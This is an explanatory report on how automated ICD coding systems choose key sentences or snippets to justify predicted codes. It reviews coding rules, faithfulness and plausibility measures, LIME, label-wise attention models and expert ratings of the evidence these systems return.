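# Key sentences as justification for AI-assigned medical codes: how they are chosen and where they mislead

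## What medical coding is and what a returned sentence can show

Medical coding means translating a patient's record into standard codes. Hospitals mostly use codes from the International Classification of Diseases. Many countries use its tenth revision, ICD-10, in which each code labels a diagnosis. E11.9, for example, means type 2 diabetes without complications. The United States uses its own modification, ICD-10-CM, which has around 68,000 diagnosis codes. It also has a separate set for procedures, ICD-10-PCS, which has 79,256 codes for fiscal year 2027, according to *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*, a notice from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists.

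Health services use the codes to compare patients across hospitals and over the years. National statistics, planning and epidemiology all draw on them (Dong, Falis and colleagues, *Automated clinical coding*, 2022), and in the United States their main use is billing. A patient's codes, together with the main diagnosis, determine how much the hospital is paid (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, *The Anatomy of Evidence*, 2025).

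Trained professionals called coders assign the codes. They work from what clinicians wrote, above all the discharge summary, which sums up a hospital stay. The British standard has four steps: analyse the record, locate candidate codes, assign, and verify. Dong and colleagues report that a coder in Scotland's health service gets through about 60 cases a day, or seven to eight minutes each, and there is usually a backlog, sometimes of many months. Accuracy averaged around 83 percent in UK studies and ranged from 50 to 98 percent between them. The usual argument for introducing software is that manual coding is slow and its accuracy uneven.

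A coder assigns codes to diagnoses made by a provider, the physician or other practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis. Two federal agencies, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and the National Center for Health Statistics, write the US coding rules. Under their *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), in force since 1 October, a diagnosis code is based on the provider's statement that the condition exists. That statement is enough, and the coder does not check it against clinical criteria. If documents conflict, the coder asks the provider. A dietitian or nurse may document a few details, such as body mass index or the stage of a pressure ulcer, but the provider must document the associated diagnosis.

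A single adjective can change which code is correct. "Probable pneumonia" is coded as pneumonia at discharge from an acute hospital, but not in an outpatient note. To check a code, a second coder or an auditor therefore needs to see the passage it came from and know where in the record that passage appears. Beckh and colleagues add that coding staff accept opaque software less readily and that such software has more difficulty passing regulatory assessments.

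### Coding as a prediction problem

Researchers have worked on automatic coding for some fifty years, for a long time with hand-written rules. Since about 2017 most of them have used deep learning, and most set the task up as multi-label classification. A document x goes in as a sequence of tokens, the words or pieces of words in which a language model processes text. Out comes a list of probabilities, one for each code the model covers:

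f(x) = (p₁, p₂, …, p_N)

The system then assigns every code whose probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. "Multi-label" means a record may receive any number of codes, so the probabilities need not add up to one. The 150 US hospital records that Li, Schlegel and colleagues examined in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) averaged about 16 codes each.

Such a model learns from old records and the codes that coders gave them. The training data don't include the coders' reasoning, and usually don't include coding guidelines. Dong and colleagues say the learning is hard partly because records are long and many codes are rare. Discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, a public set of de-identified US intensive-care records, average about 1,500 words and sometimes exceed 10,000 tokens. Around 5,000 of the codes appear fewer than ten times in the training data. Models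 still make enough mistakes that a person has to review their output. In 2022 the best models reached a micro-F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly assigned codes) of just under 60 percent on the full set of 8,932 codes from the older ICD-9. Checking only the top-ranked codes is an easier test. Li and colleagues report that about 78 percent of the eight codes ranked highest for a MIMIC-III record by PLM-ICD, a widely used model from 2022, are correct.

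The classifier gives the reviewer a probability for each code. This output doesn't identify any passage, so developers have to add a procedure that picks a key sentence, which is a sentence from the record that the system returns in support of a code. These procedures vary widely, and what a reviewer may conclude from a key sentence depends on which procedure picked it.

### Three questions about one sentence

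An invented record of four sentences will serve as the running example:

1. Known type 2 diabetes, on metformin.
2. No evidence of pneumonia.
3. Creatinine up from 0.9 to 2.1 mg/dL.
4. Insulin started.

Metformin is a tablet that lowers blood sugar. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, so a rise of this size suggests that they are failing. A coder who follows the US rules would assign E11.9 based on sentence 1, plus Z79.84 for long-term use of an oral diabetes drug if the metformin is a continuing treatment. Pneumonia gets no code. The kidney problem does not get one yet either, because coders do not code an abnormal laboratory result from a hospital stay unless the provider indicates that it is clinically significant.

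Suppose a system suggests codes for this record and returns a sentence with each. We can ask whether the sentence supports the code, whether it drove the model's prediction, and whether showing it helps the person who reviews the suggestion. People easily confuse these questions because a good sentence would seem to do all three.

A model might suggest the code for pneumonia because the word "pneumonia" occurs in sentence 2, and return that sentence as the justification. The sentence caused the prediction but contradicts the code. Showing it is still useful, because the coder quickly sees the negation and rejects the code.

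The reverse can happen with the diabetes code, where a returned sentence may support the code well without being the main reason the classifier suggested it. Imagine software that finds key sentences by searching the record for the words in the code's title. It returns sentence 1, which is as good support as a coder could want. But the search ran separately from the classifier, whose probability may have come largely from the insulin in sentence 4. Insulin would be poor support, because doctors also give it to lower dangerously high potassium, a common problem in kidney failure. Even a perfect sentence may not help a coder who had already read it and would have assigned E11.9 anyway.

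The creatinine sentence can support a diagnosis clinically without supporting a code. A kidney specialist might well accept a doubling of creatinine as evidence of acute kidney injury, but a coder is not allowed to assign a code from it. If the provider has ordered further tests or prescribed treatment, CMS and NCHS consider it appropriate for the coder to ask whether the finding belongs on the list. In that case, the key sentence justifies the query but not the code. Beckh and colleagues found a similar problem with drugs. Their models returned "acyclovir" along with "shingles", and "ACE", for a class of blood-pressure drugs, along with "hypertension". They argue that a drug taken before admission hints at a disease but should not be the main explanation, and that a drug given after the diagnosis is no explanation at all.

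The returned sentence can sometimes lead a coder to accept a wrong code. Suppose the system suggests Z79.4, long-term use of insulin, and shows sentence 4, "Insulin started." A hurried coder accepts the code because both mention insulin. But the rules exclude this code when staff give insulin temporarily to control a type 2 patient's blood sugar during the stay, and sentence 4 doesn't show whether that was the case. If the rest of the record would have shown that the code was wrong, the coder's mistake is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and the reviewer could have known it.

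Highlights can help users even when they don't show how the model reached its output or mark evidence in the text. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on how to evaluate explanations of language software, describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted content words go with correct answers.

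### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility and faithfulness are the established terms for the properties behind the first two questions. Both describe a rationale, which is all the text returned as the reason for one code. Plausibility is how well the rationale agrees with what human experts accept as evidence. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used to make its prediction. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing the rationale with passages that professional coders have marked, or by asking experts to rate it. Measuring faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

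Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since it persuades the judge without informing them. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful. If they understood the model that well, they would not need an explanation. Passages marked by experts should not be the standard either, because an explanation has to be just as faithful when the prediction is wrong. The pneumonia case supports this, because "No evidence of pneumonia" accurately explains that model's error but would score poorly in any comparison with coders'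 evidence.

In practice, too, a method can do better on one of the two properties and worse on the other. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text collections with human-marked rationales, including film reviews labelled positive or negative. They used several methods to rank the words of each review by their importance to a model. Attention weights, which are part of the model itself, agreed better with the human marks than LIME, which repeatedly alters the text and records how the output changes (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the prediction more, by an average of 0.187, against 0.129 for attention weights.

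There is no such score for the third question, so answering it requires a trial with reviewers. As the punctuation example shows, explanations could do well in that trial without being faithful.

### The two scores, worked through

The deletion test on the film reviews is one of a pair that DeYoung and colleagues proposed and that coding researchers have since adopted. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability the model gives to code j on the full record x. Let r be the rationale on its own, and x∖r the record with the rationale cut out. Then

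sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores both measure a fall in the predicted probability. A small sufficiency score is good because the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction, while a large comprehensiveness score is good because the probability falls substantially without the rationale. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the probability rose after the deletion, which would be strange if the deleted text had been the reason for the prediction.

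For the diabetes code in the invented record, with sentence 1 as the rationale, let the model behave like this:

| Text given to the model | Probability of the diabetes code | Fall from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 0.92 | – |
| Sentence 1 only | 0.88 | 0.04 (sufficiency) |
| Sentences 2, 3 and 4 | 0.85 | 0.07 (comprehensiveness) |

The sufficiency score is excellent, but the comprehensiveness score is low, even though the model may have used sentence 1 fully when it was there. With sentence 1 removed, the text still contains "Insulin started", and insulin and diabetes appear together so often in the model's training records that the probability barely changes. DeYoung and colleagues take a low comprehensiveness score as a sign that the rationale did not influence the prediction, but that conclusion does not follow here.

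The model may also have relied on the insulin all along and used sentence 1 only when it had nothing else, since that would fit the same three numbers. More deletions would help a little. If the probability stayed high when either sentence 1 or sentence 4 was removed but collapsed when both were, then either sentence can substitute for the other. We still wouldn't know how much each contributed when both were present.

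Jacovi and Goldberg trace the difficulty to an assumption shared by all tests of this type, that different parts of the input contribute independently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a parallel example from credit scoring. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so testing one factor at a time shows no effect from either.

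One remedy is to delete words in rounds. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) describes a procedure that masks the words ranked most important, retrains the model, ranks the remaining words and repeats. A faithful ranking should then pick up the redundant evidence in a later round. Retraining in every round takes a lot of compute, and the procedure tests the ranking method, so a coder cannot use it to determine whether a particular sentence mattered for one patient.

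Medical records are especially poorly suited to comprehensiveness tests because they repeat so much. Clinicians copy text forward from note to note, a habit known as note bloat, and Beckh and colleagues found models returning "hypertension" from four places in the same record. Deleting any one of the four would probably not change the prediction, so a single sentence is likely to get a low comprehensiveness score even when it is sound and the model used it.

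A large fall is more informative because it shows that the prediction depended at least partly on the deleted text. But a record with text missing, or one reduced to a single sentence, is unlike any record in the model's training data, and this may account for part of the change.

The two scores can also disagree about which of two rationales is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a toy model of four input features. With scores rescaled so that the full input gets 1.0, one pair of features scores 0.35 on its own and leaves a score of 0.25 when removed. Another pair scores 0.30 on its own and leaves only 0.05. The first pair wins on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. They see no error in either measure. A rationale can be presented as enough for the prediction or as something the prediction depends on, and which claim matters depends on the explanation's purpose.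 A coder looking for a passage to cite needs something closer to the first claim. Someone who wants to know whether the model would still suggest the code if the diabetes entry turned out to be a copying error needs the second. In 2019 DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes it as an open validation problem, with proxies that rest on different assumptions.

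Published figures also need care because the same names cover different calculations. For methods that rank tokens, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the falls over rationales of several lengths, from the top 1 percent of tokens to the top 50 percent. Li and colleagues replaced the probability of a single code with a measure of coding performance. In their experiments, this was the share of correct codes among the five or eight ranked highest. The invented record would probably show no fall on that measure. The diabetes code has a probability of 0.92, 0.88 or 0.85 depending on the text, so it is always above a 0.5 threshold and most likely stays near the top of the ranking.

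## An early classifier that cited text snippets and laboratory values

*Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated ICD Coding* (Xu, Lam and colleagues, 2018) describes an early classifier that returned laboratory tests and prescriptions as evidence alongside snippets of text. Researchers at the software company Petuum and the Cleveland Clinic built it, then trained and tested it on 44,659 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. They translated the ICD-9 codes into ICD-10 and kept 32 that were among the 50 most frequent both in MIMIC-III and in a national US hospital. These include type 2 diabetes (E11.9), pneumonia (J18.9) and acute kidney failure (N17.9), so they cover the conditions in the invented record.

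### Separate models for notes and tables

A convolutional neural network scanned the free text for informative runs of two, three or four words and gave each code a probability. Xu and colleagues also gave the network keywords from clinical guidelines. A second model compared physicians' written diagnoses, such as "Acute on Chronic Kidney Failure", with the codes' titles and synonyms, and ranked the codes by similarity.

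The classifier used decision trees for the data in tables. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of questions about the input. Each input from the tables was a yes or no value: whether each of 753 laboratory tests was abnormal, whether the patient had a prescription for each of 1,135 drugs, and whether the laboratory had found each of 363 organisms. If a patient had the same test several times, the classifier used the majority result. It treated a missing test as normal.

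This discards most of the information a reader would want from the creatinine sentence. The trees receive the same input for a creatinine of 2.1 as for one of 6, and the same for a rise as for a fall. A patient with five normal results followed by two high ones counts as normal, although the late rise would worry a kidney specialist.

The system then added up the models' probabilities for each code j, using weights α that sum to one:

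Pⱼ = α₁Pⱼ⁽¹⁾ + α₂Pⱼ⁽²⁾ + … + α_K Pⱼ⁽ᴷ⁾

Xu and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on a separate set of admissions. If a patient had no data for one of the models, that model's weight went to the text model.

The full system, which chose among 32 frequent ICD-9 codes, reached a micro-F1 of 0.763 on 9,020 test admissions. Choosing from the full set of codes is much harder, so scores on that task are not comparable. The largest single gain came from the guideline keywords, which raised the micro-F1 from 0.691 to 0.763. Adding the tables and the diagnosis ranking raised it only from 0.7632 to 0.7633, but raised the micro-AUC from 0.942 to 0.954. The micro-AUC measures how well the probabilities separate correct from incorrect codes across all thresholds.

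### How the system picked its snippets

To find evidence in the notes, Xu and colleagues traced every path through the neural network from a word to a code. They multiplied the values and connection weights along each path, then added up the products. The total is an attribution score, an estimate of how much one part of the input contributed to a prediction. Like gradient methods, this calculation uses the network's internal numbers.

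Neighbouring words with non-zero scores formed a snippet, and the snippet's rank depended on its highest-scoring word, so a snippet could rank highly because of one word even if the others were unrelated. The top snippet for hypertension was "coumadin, HTN, COPD, Hepatocellular carcinoma". HTN is the usual abbreviation for hypertension, but the other terms refer to a blood thinner, a lung disease and a liver cancer.

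### LIME, step by step

For the tables, Xu and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only a model's inputs and outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it as a way to explain any classifier. The idea is that even a complicated model may behave simply for patients similar to the one being explained, so a linear formula can approximate it there.

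In an invented example, a patient has high creatinine and high urea nitrogen, another waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The model gives acute kidney failure a probability of 0.90. LIME makes copies of the patient's data in which one or both results are changed to normal, runs the model on each copy, and records the probability. It then weights each copy by how closely it resembles the real patient. In this example, the weight halves with each result changed.

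Next LIME fits a linear formula g to the model's probabilities f, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted squared error as small as possible:

Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over all copies z. With C = 1 for high creatinine and U = 1 for high urea nitrogen (0 if normal), the best fit is

g = 0.16 + 0.57 C + 0.17 U

| Creatinine | Urea nitrogen | Weight | Model's probability | Formula's value |
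|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| High | Normal | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Normal | High | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Normal | Normal | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The last step is to read off the coefficients. Creatinine has the larger one, so LIME lists it as the most important result. When there are hundreds of tests, LIME first selects a small number of features and fits the formula to those, because readers would struggle to take in hundreds of coefficients.

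### Why the results vary, and what they cost

Two tests have only four combinations, so LIME can try them all. With 753 tests, it has to draw a random sample, and a different sample can give a different result. Even in the small example, leaving out the last row changes the creatinine coefficient to 0.60, while leaving out the third row gives 0.50. The result also depends on the chosen weights. If all four rows counted equally, the coefficients would be 0.55 and 0.15.

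Decision trees seem to be hard for LIME to explain. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) created artificial data with eight features and knew which three mattered for each group of cases. They trained tree-based models on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. Different runs selected different features. LIME also tended to pick the features that sorted cases into groups, and often missed those that decided the outcome within a group. Sampling much closer to one of the cases recovered the right features, but a hospital wouldn't know the right features in advance, so it couldn't tell how closely to sample. On another tree-based model, which predicted the risk of criminal reoffending, Zhang and colleagues found little variation between runs.

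Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the variation between runs on census data with 12 features, using 5,000 altered copies per explanation. The typical rank correlation between two runs on the same person was 0.944, where 1 means an identical order. The top three features usually stayed the same, which is reassuring for a reviewer who sees only a short list, though the medical tables have far more than 12 features. The linear formula's poor fit is more worrying, since it typically accounted for only about 55 percent of the variation in the model's output around that person.

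Laboratory results are also difficult because they depend on one another, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME's usual sampling ignores this. Creatinine and urea nitrogen normally rise together in kidney failure, but LIME varies them separately. Many of the altered copies therefore describe patients a doctor would rarely see, and the model's answers for them carry as much weight as any others at the same distance.

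Running LIME many times and summarising the results would reduce the random variation, but *Green LIME* (2025) notes that this takes a lot of computation. A single explanation requires thousands of runs of the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction from a large image-recognition network took about ten minutes. At that speed, explaining 16 codes one after the other would take two hours and 40 minutes, far longer than a coder spends on the whole record.

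Hardware has improved since 2016, and a text classifier that returns all its probabilities at once can use the same 5,000 runs for every code. But each code still needs its own linear fit, so explaining the thousands of codes a reviewer might ask about, rather than only the suggested ones, multiplies that work. In a system like that of Xu and colleagues, where every code has its own decision tree, it also multiplies the queries. Long notes make each run slower, and they contain hundreds of different words whose effects LIME has to separate, so a stable result takes more copies.

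### What the system returned

For type 2 diabetes, the top-ranked text snippet contained "DM II", and "Metformin 850 mg po" came fifth. Glucose headed the list of laboratory tests, and insulin and metformin headed the prescriptions. Xu and colleagues point out that glucose and insulin were not among the top keywords from the text, so the tables added information that those keywords lacked. However, the next laboratory tests on the list were basophils (a type of white blood cell) and lactate dehydrogenase (a general marker of tissue damage), neither of which is evidence of diabetes.

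The laboratory list for acute kidney failure began with creatinine and urea nitrogen. The fifth text snippet recorded that the patient injected drugs and had used heroin, barbiturates and cocaine. Xu and colleagues read this history as a possible cause of the kidney failure. A clinician might find the snippet useful, but a coder couldn't assign N17.9 from it, because a possible cause doesn't establish that the kidneys failed.

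The evidence for unspecified anaemia (D64.9) was less relevant. The first snippet was "Right Ventricular", which refers to the heart, the second contained the word "anemia", and the third was about pneumonia. Haemoglobin, the standard test for anaemia, ranked tenth among the laboratory tests, though the closely related haematocrit ranked first. The top-ranked prescriptions were an antibiotic, a blood thinner and a salt solution for flushing drips, which many intensive-care patients receive whatever their diagnosis.

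Xu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, whose AUC for anaemia was only about 0.7. Codes with an AUC above 0.9 had more relevant evidence. The paper gives only one example of a poorly predicted code, but the explanation is reasonable, since a faithful method should return irrelevant details if the model relies on them. LIME can also produce odd features through its own sampling or a poor linear fit, and a reviewer who sees "pO2" under anaemia can't tell whether the classifier or LIME is the source.

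The lists also don't show how much each source contributed to the prediction, because each source is ranked separately. Suppose the text model has a weight of 0.8 and assigns a code a probability of 0.9, while the laboratory model has a weight of 0.2 and assigns it 0.3. The combined probability is 0.78, so the system suggests the code and shows the top laboratory test beside it, even though the laboratory model's probability alone would have been too low to suggest the code.

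To test the system's evidence, Xu and colleagues asked three physicians to mark what determined the code in 25 samples covering five codes. They measured agreement by dividing the number of items that both sides chose by the number that either chose. If a physician marks creatinine and urea nitrogen and the system returns creatinine and monocytes, they share one of three items, so the score is 0.33. On tables, agreement averaged 0.31 between the system and the physicians and 0.50 among the physicians. On text, the averages were 0.18 and 0.28. Part of the disagreement on text arose because one physician tended to highlight whole sentences while the other two tended to highlight keywords.

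This small experiment tested the plausibility of the evidence, but not whether the evidence had driven the combined prediction. It slightly favoured the system, which returned exactly as many items as the physician had marked and so did not have to determine how many to return. Because the judges were practising physicians, agreement with them does not show whether a coder could use the evidence.

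### What a laboratory value can justify

Xu and colleagues consider the tables most valuable when the text offers little evidence for a code. But those are the cases where the tables are least useful to a US hospital coder, because glucose and insulin entries without a provider's diagnosis may justify a query to the provider but not the code E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications).

The current CMS and NCHS guidelines give laboratory values a supporting role. A secondary diagnosis belongs on a hospital claim only if it affected the patient's care, for instance by requiring evaluation, treatment or closer monitoring. Once the provider has documented acute kidney injury, repeated creatinine tests can help show that staff were monitoring it. If the provider calls the raised creatinine significant but names no disease, the coder can report a code for the abnormal finding rather than N17.9.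 The outpatient rules are somewhat looser and let a coder use a confirmed diagnosis from a physician's written interpretation of a test, but the diagnosis must still come from the physician.

Some payers also require specific laboratory values. South Korea's public claims reviewer, the Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service, applies its own criteria for certain diagnoses, which can differ from the national coding guidelines. Shin and Hwang report in *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* (2026) that the agency requires a defined rise in creatinine for acute kidney injury. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, it may require proof of drainage or another qualifying treatment even when the diagnosis is clinically established. Hospitals learn of a denial 9 to 18 months after discharge, and they lose part of the payment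 and part of an annual bonus for accurate coding. Shin and Hwang argue that coders respond by avoiding diagnoses the agency has rejected before, even when they are justified.

The sentence "Creatinine up from 0.9 to 2.1 mg/dL" in the invented record therefore serves a different purpose in the two systems. In the United States, it corroborates the diagnosis once the provider has answered a query with "acute kidney injury". Under the Korean criteria, it would be required for payment in addition to the diagnosis.

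The sentence is incomplete even as a clinical criterion, because it gives no dates. *Shortcomings of Administrative Data to Derive Preventive Strategies*, a study of patients at a German hospital, sets out the thresholds for acute kidney injury in the international KDIGO guidelines. Creatinine must rise by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times its baseline within seven days, unless the patient meets the criterion for low urine output. The invented patient's creatinine rose by 1.2 mg/dL, to 2.3 times the earlier value, which is easily enough. But if the 0.9 came from a test two years ago, the patient might have chronic kidney disease. Triep, Leichtle and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world Health Data and Precision for the Diagnosis of Acute Kidney Injury*, stress that distinguishing acute from chronic disease takes earlier measurements and several values over time. When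 a system returns only the word "Creatinine", as Xu and colleagues' did, the reviewer has to look up the values and their dates.

Coding advice also differs by country. According to *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study, the German Society of Nephrology recommends N17 whenever a case meets the KDIGO definition. France's coding agency reserves N17 for injury to the kidney tissue and assigns another code when the kidneys work poorly without such injury. In France, a creatinine value alone therefore cannot justify N17, however carefully the system dates it.

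### Structured data beside the code in 2026

Shin and Hwang's 820-bed hospital now checks for such problems before it submits a claim. Every night, software compares patients' data with 96 rules based largely on the payer's criteria. For kidney injury, it calculates the rise in creatinine using results from as far back as a year before admission. Each morning, coders receive the flagged cases with the laboratory values or procedures that the rule used.

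These values explain the flag faithfully, unlike LIME's, because the rule uses nothing else, but the flag can still be wrong. In the year to June 2026, the system flagged 576 cases and coders confirmed 50 errors. They confirmed 4 out of 165 for acute kidney injury and 2 out of 91 for pleural effusion. Shin and Hwang single out both sets of rules for refinement. Some of the unchanged codes may be correct under the coding guidelines but still fail the payer's review, which was not yet complete. The same department designed the system and judged its flags, so an independent check might give different figures.

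The accompanying values appear to save time. Coders were not timed, but they estimated that they could settle most flags in about a minute without reading the full chart. They put kidney injury at five to ten minutes because they had to study the trend.

Machine-learning systems, by contrast, increasingly merge the tables with the text. The software in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) writes the structured data out as words and passes them to the language model that processes the notes. This improves coding without a separate model for tables. In principle, any method that highlights text could then also highlight a laboratory value.

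Bohra and Bohra (2026), in *Multimodal Dual-Encoder Retrieval for Automated ICD Coding*, combine laboratory data and notes to retrieve a shortlist of codes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from 2025, then reorders the list and writes a short reason for each code. The sample reason cites persistently high fasting glucose and ongoing insulin therapy as strong signs of type 2 diabetes with hyperglycaemia. It is easier to read than LIME's list of test names, but it also doesn't mention a provider's diagnosis, which a US coder needs. The language model works from a summary of the record and has no part in the retrieval, so its reasons cannot show why a code reached the shortlist. Bohra and Bohra evaluate the codes and their order, but not the written reasons.

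## Ranking sentences by attention, and testing whether the weights explain

Path tracing and LIME both explain a prediction after the classifier has made it. A model with attention computes a weight for every position in the record while making the prediction, so it can rank the text without thousands of extra runs. Since 2018, papers on several coding models have presented these weights as the models' explanations, but researchers disagree about whether the weights explain the predictions.

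### A separate set of weights for each code

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, introduced the design that later models built on. They called their model CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification) and trained it on 47,724 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III to predict 8,922 ICD-9 codes. Its first layer moves a window of ten words along the text and turns each window into a vector hₙ, a list of 50 numbers. An ordinary convolutional classifier would then keep the largest value of each number anywhere in the record, which leaves a single vector for all the codes. CAML builds a separate vector for each code j:

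αⱼₙ = exp(uⱼ · hₙ) / Σₘ exp(uⱼ · hₘ)

vⱼ = Σₙ αⱼₙ hₙ

pⱼ = σ(βⱼ · vⱼ + bⱼ)

The first line compares every window with uⱼ, a vector learned for code j, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. The second line uses those weights to average the windows. The third multiplies the average by another learned vector, adds an offset, and uses σ to turn the score into a probability. In this method, called label-wise attention, each code has its own u, so the same record gets different weights for diabetes and pneumonia. It also improved the coding, with CAML reaching a micro-F1 of 0.539, against 0.419 for a convolutional network without attention.

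The weights depend only on the differences between the windows' products with uⱼ. If a record had only three windows and their products were 3, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Products of −5, −7 and −8 would give the same weights. The top-weighted passage is therefore the best match in this record, but it may still be a poor match. CAML can return a top passage for any of its 8,922 codes, even if the record contains nothing relevant.

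For some codes, no passage could be enough to justify the code. *An explainable CNN approach for medical codes prediction from clinical text* (Hu, Teng and colleagues, 2021) added CAML's attention to a wider convolutional layer and treated the snippet with the highest weight as the most important. For the code for hyponatraemia, a low sodium level, one of the snippets from the wide network began with that word. A narrow version, which had zero precision on this code, returned text about peritonitis and renal failure. But both versions had zero precision on unspecified anaemia, which had also given Xu and colleagues trouble. ICD-9 has more than 50 codes for anaemia with a particular cause, and the unspecified code is right only if none of those causes appears in the record. A snippet can show that the patient has anaemia, but not that the cause is missing from the rest of the record. E11.9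 in the invented record raises the same difficulty, because "Known type 2 diabetes, on metformin" doesn't establish the "without complications" in the code's title.

Preparing the text can also remove evidence before the model assigns any weights. Mullenbach and colleagues deleted every token that contained no letters, which removed "500" but kept "250mg". The creatinine sentence in the invented record would become "Creatinine up from to mg/dL". One snippet they printed, for systolic heart failure, mentions an ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) without its number. They also cut off each summary after 2,500 tokens. Hu and colleagues, who used the same limit, report that about 90 percent of the summaries are shorter. In the rest, a diagnosis that appears only after the cutoff cannot affect the prediction or be highlighted.

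### Words within sentences, then sentences within the record

CAML weights windows of words and has no notion of a sentence. Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Automated Coding of Clinical Notes using Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Networks*, built a model that has two layers of attention, one for words and one for sentences. In this model, HLAN, a recurrent network processes the words of each sentence in order, forwards and backwards, and produces a vector hᵣᵢ for word i of sentence r. For code j, the model averages these into a sentence vector:

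cⱼᵣ = Σᵢ αⱼᵣᵢ hᵣᵢ

A second recurrent network runs over the sentence vectors in the same way and turns each cⱼᵣ into a new vector sⱼᵣ. The model then averages those into a vector for the whole record, from which it calculates the probability:

dⱼ = Σᵣ γⱼᵣ sⱼᵣ

The word weights α add up to one within each sentence, and the sentence weights γ add up to one across the record. Both come from the same kind of comparison as in CAML, with a learned vector per code at each level, and both therefore depend on the code. HAN, an older design, has one set of weights for all codes, so it highlights the same text for atrial fibrillation and heart failure. In HA-GRU, also older, only the sentence weights depend on the code.

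For one patient with atrial fibrillation and congestive heart failure, HLAN gave high weights to "a fib" in the medical history and "atrial fibrillation" in the discharge diagnosis for the first code, and to "chf" for the second. The model had never received the codes' titles, so it learned the abbreviations from the coded records alone. It also highlighted "age" and "drugs", which Dong and colleagues consider too general to bear on either diagnosis.

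To colour each word, they multiplied its weight by its sentence's weight and by five, and capped the result at one. For heart failure, the history sentence had a weight of 0.8. Within it, "chf" had a weight of 0.888, so its product was 3.55 and it was shown in full colour. "Ef", for ejection fraction, had a weight of 0.112 and a product of 0.45. The cap hides differences among the strongest words, because a word with all of its sentence's weight is shown in full colour whether the sentence's weight is 0.2 or 0.8.

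HLAN performed better when it divided the record into 100 chunks of 25 tokens than when it used real sentences, with a micro-F1 of 0.640 against 0.614 on the 50 most frequent codes. Dong and colleagues think that fitting real sentences into a fixed size removed some of the text. The top chunk for atrial fibrillation starts with "arthritis", runs through the medication list and the discharge diagnosis, and ends with "discharge condition death". A coder can use it, but it is hardly a sentence. HLAN also needs so much memory that it could not be trained on the full set of codes, and Dong and colleagues recommend it for 50 codes or fewer when computing resources are limited.

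### From token weights to a key sentence

A model that gives weights only to tokens or short windows needs a rule for picking a sentence, and different rules can pick different sentences. Suppose the first sentence of the invented record were lengthened to "Patient has longstanding type 2 diabetes managed with metformin tablets," and each of its ten words had a weight of 0.05 for the diabetes code. In "Insulin started", the first word has a weight of 0.30 and the second has 0. The remaining 0.20 is elsewhere in the record.

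| Rule | "Insulin started" | The diabetes sentence | Key sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single weight | 0.30 | 0.05 | "Insulin started" |
| Sum of the weights | 0.30 | 0.50 | The diabetes sentence |
| Average weight per word | 0.15 | 0.05 | "Insulin started" |

Every row has the same model, record and probability, but the reviewer sees good support for the code under one rule and poor support under the other two. The sum has the clearest meaning for a model like CAML, because it is the sentence's share of the average from which the model calculates the score. But the sum also favours long sentences, even when no word in them stands out.

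Mullenbach and colleagues returned snippets instead of sentences. Each snippet was the four-word run with the most weight, plus five words on either side for context. The invented record would yield a snippet around "insulin", because no four words of the diabetes sentence total more than 0.20. *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used the same rule. In one of its sample questions, about tooth decay, the four top-weighted words were "and right heart catheterization". The only relevant words, "multiple dental extractions", were included as context. A reader who finds such a snippet helpful may be relying on words that the method did not select.

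### How a physician and professional coders rated the snippets

Mullenbach and colleagues drew 100 predicted codes at random and showed a physician one snippet from each of four methods, without naming the methods. He marked every snippet that he felt adequately explained the code, and could also mark some as highly informative.

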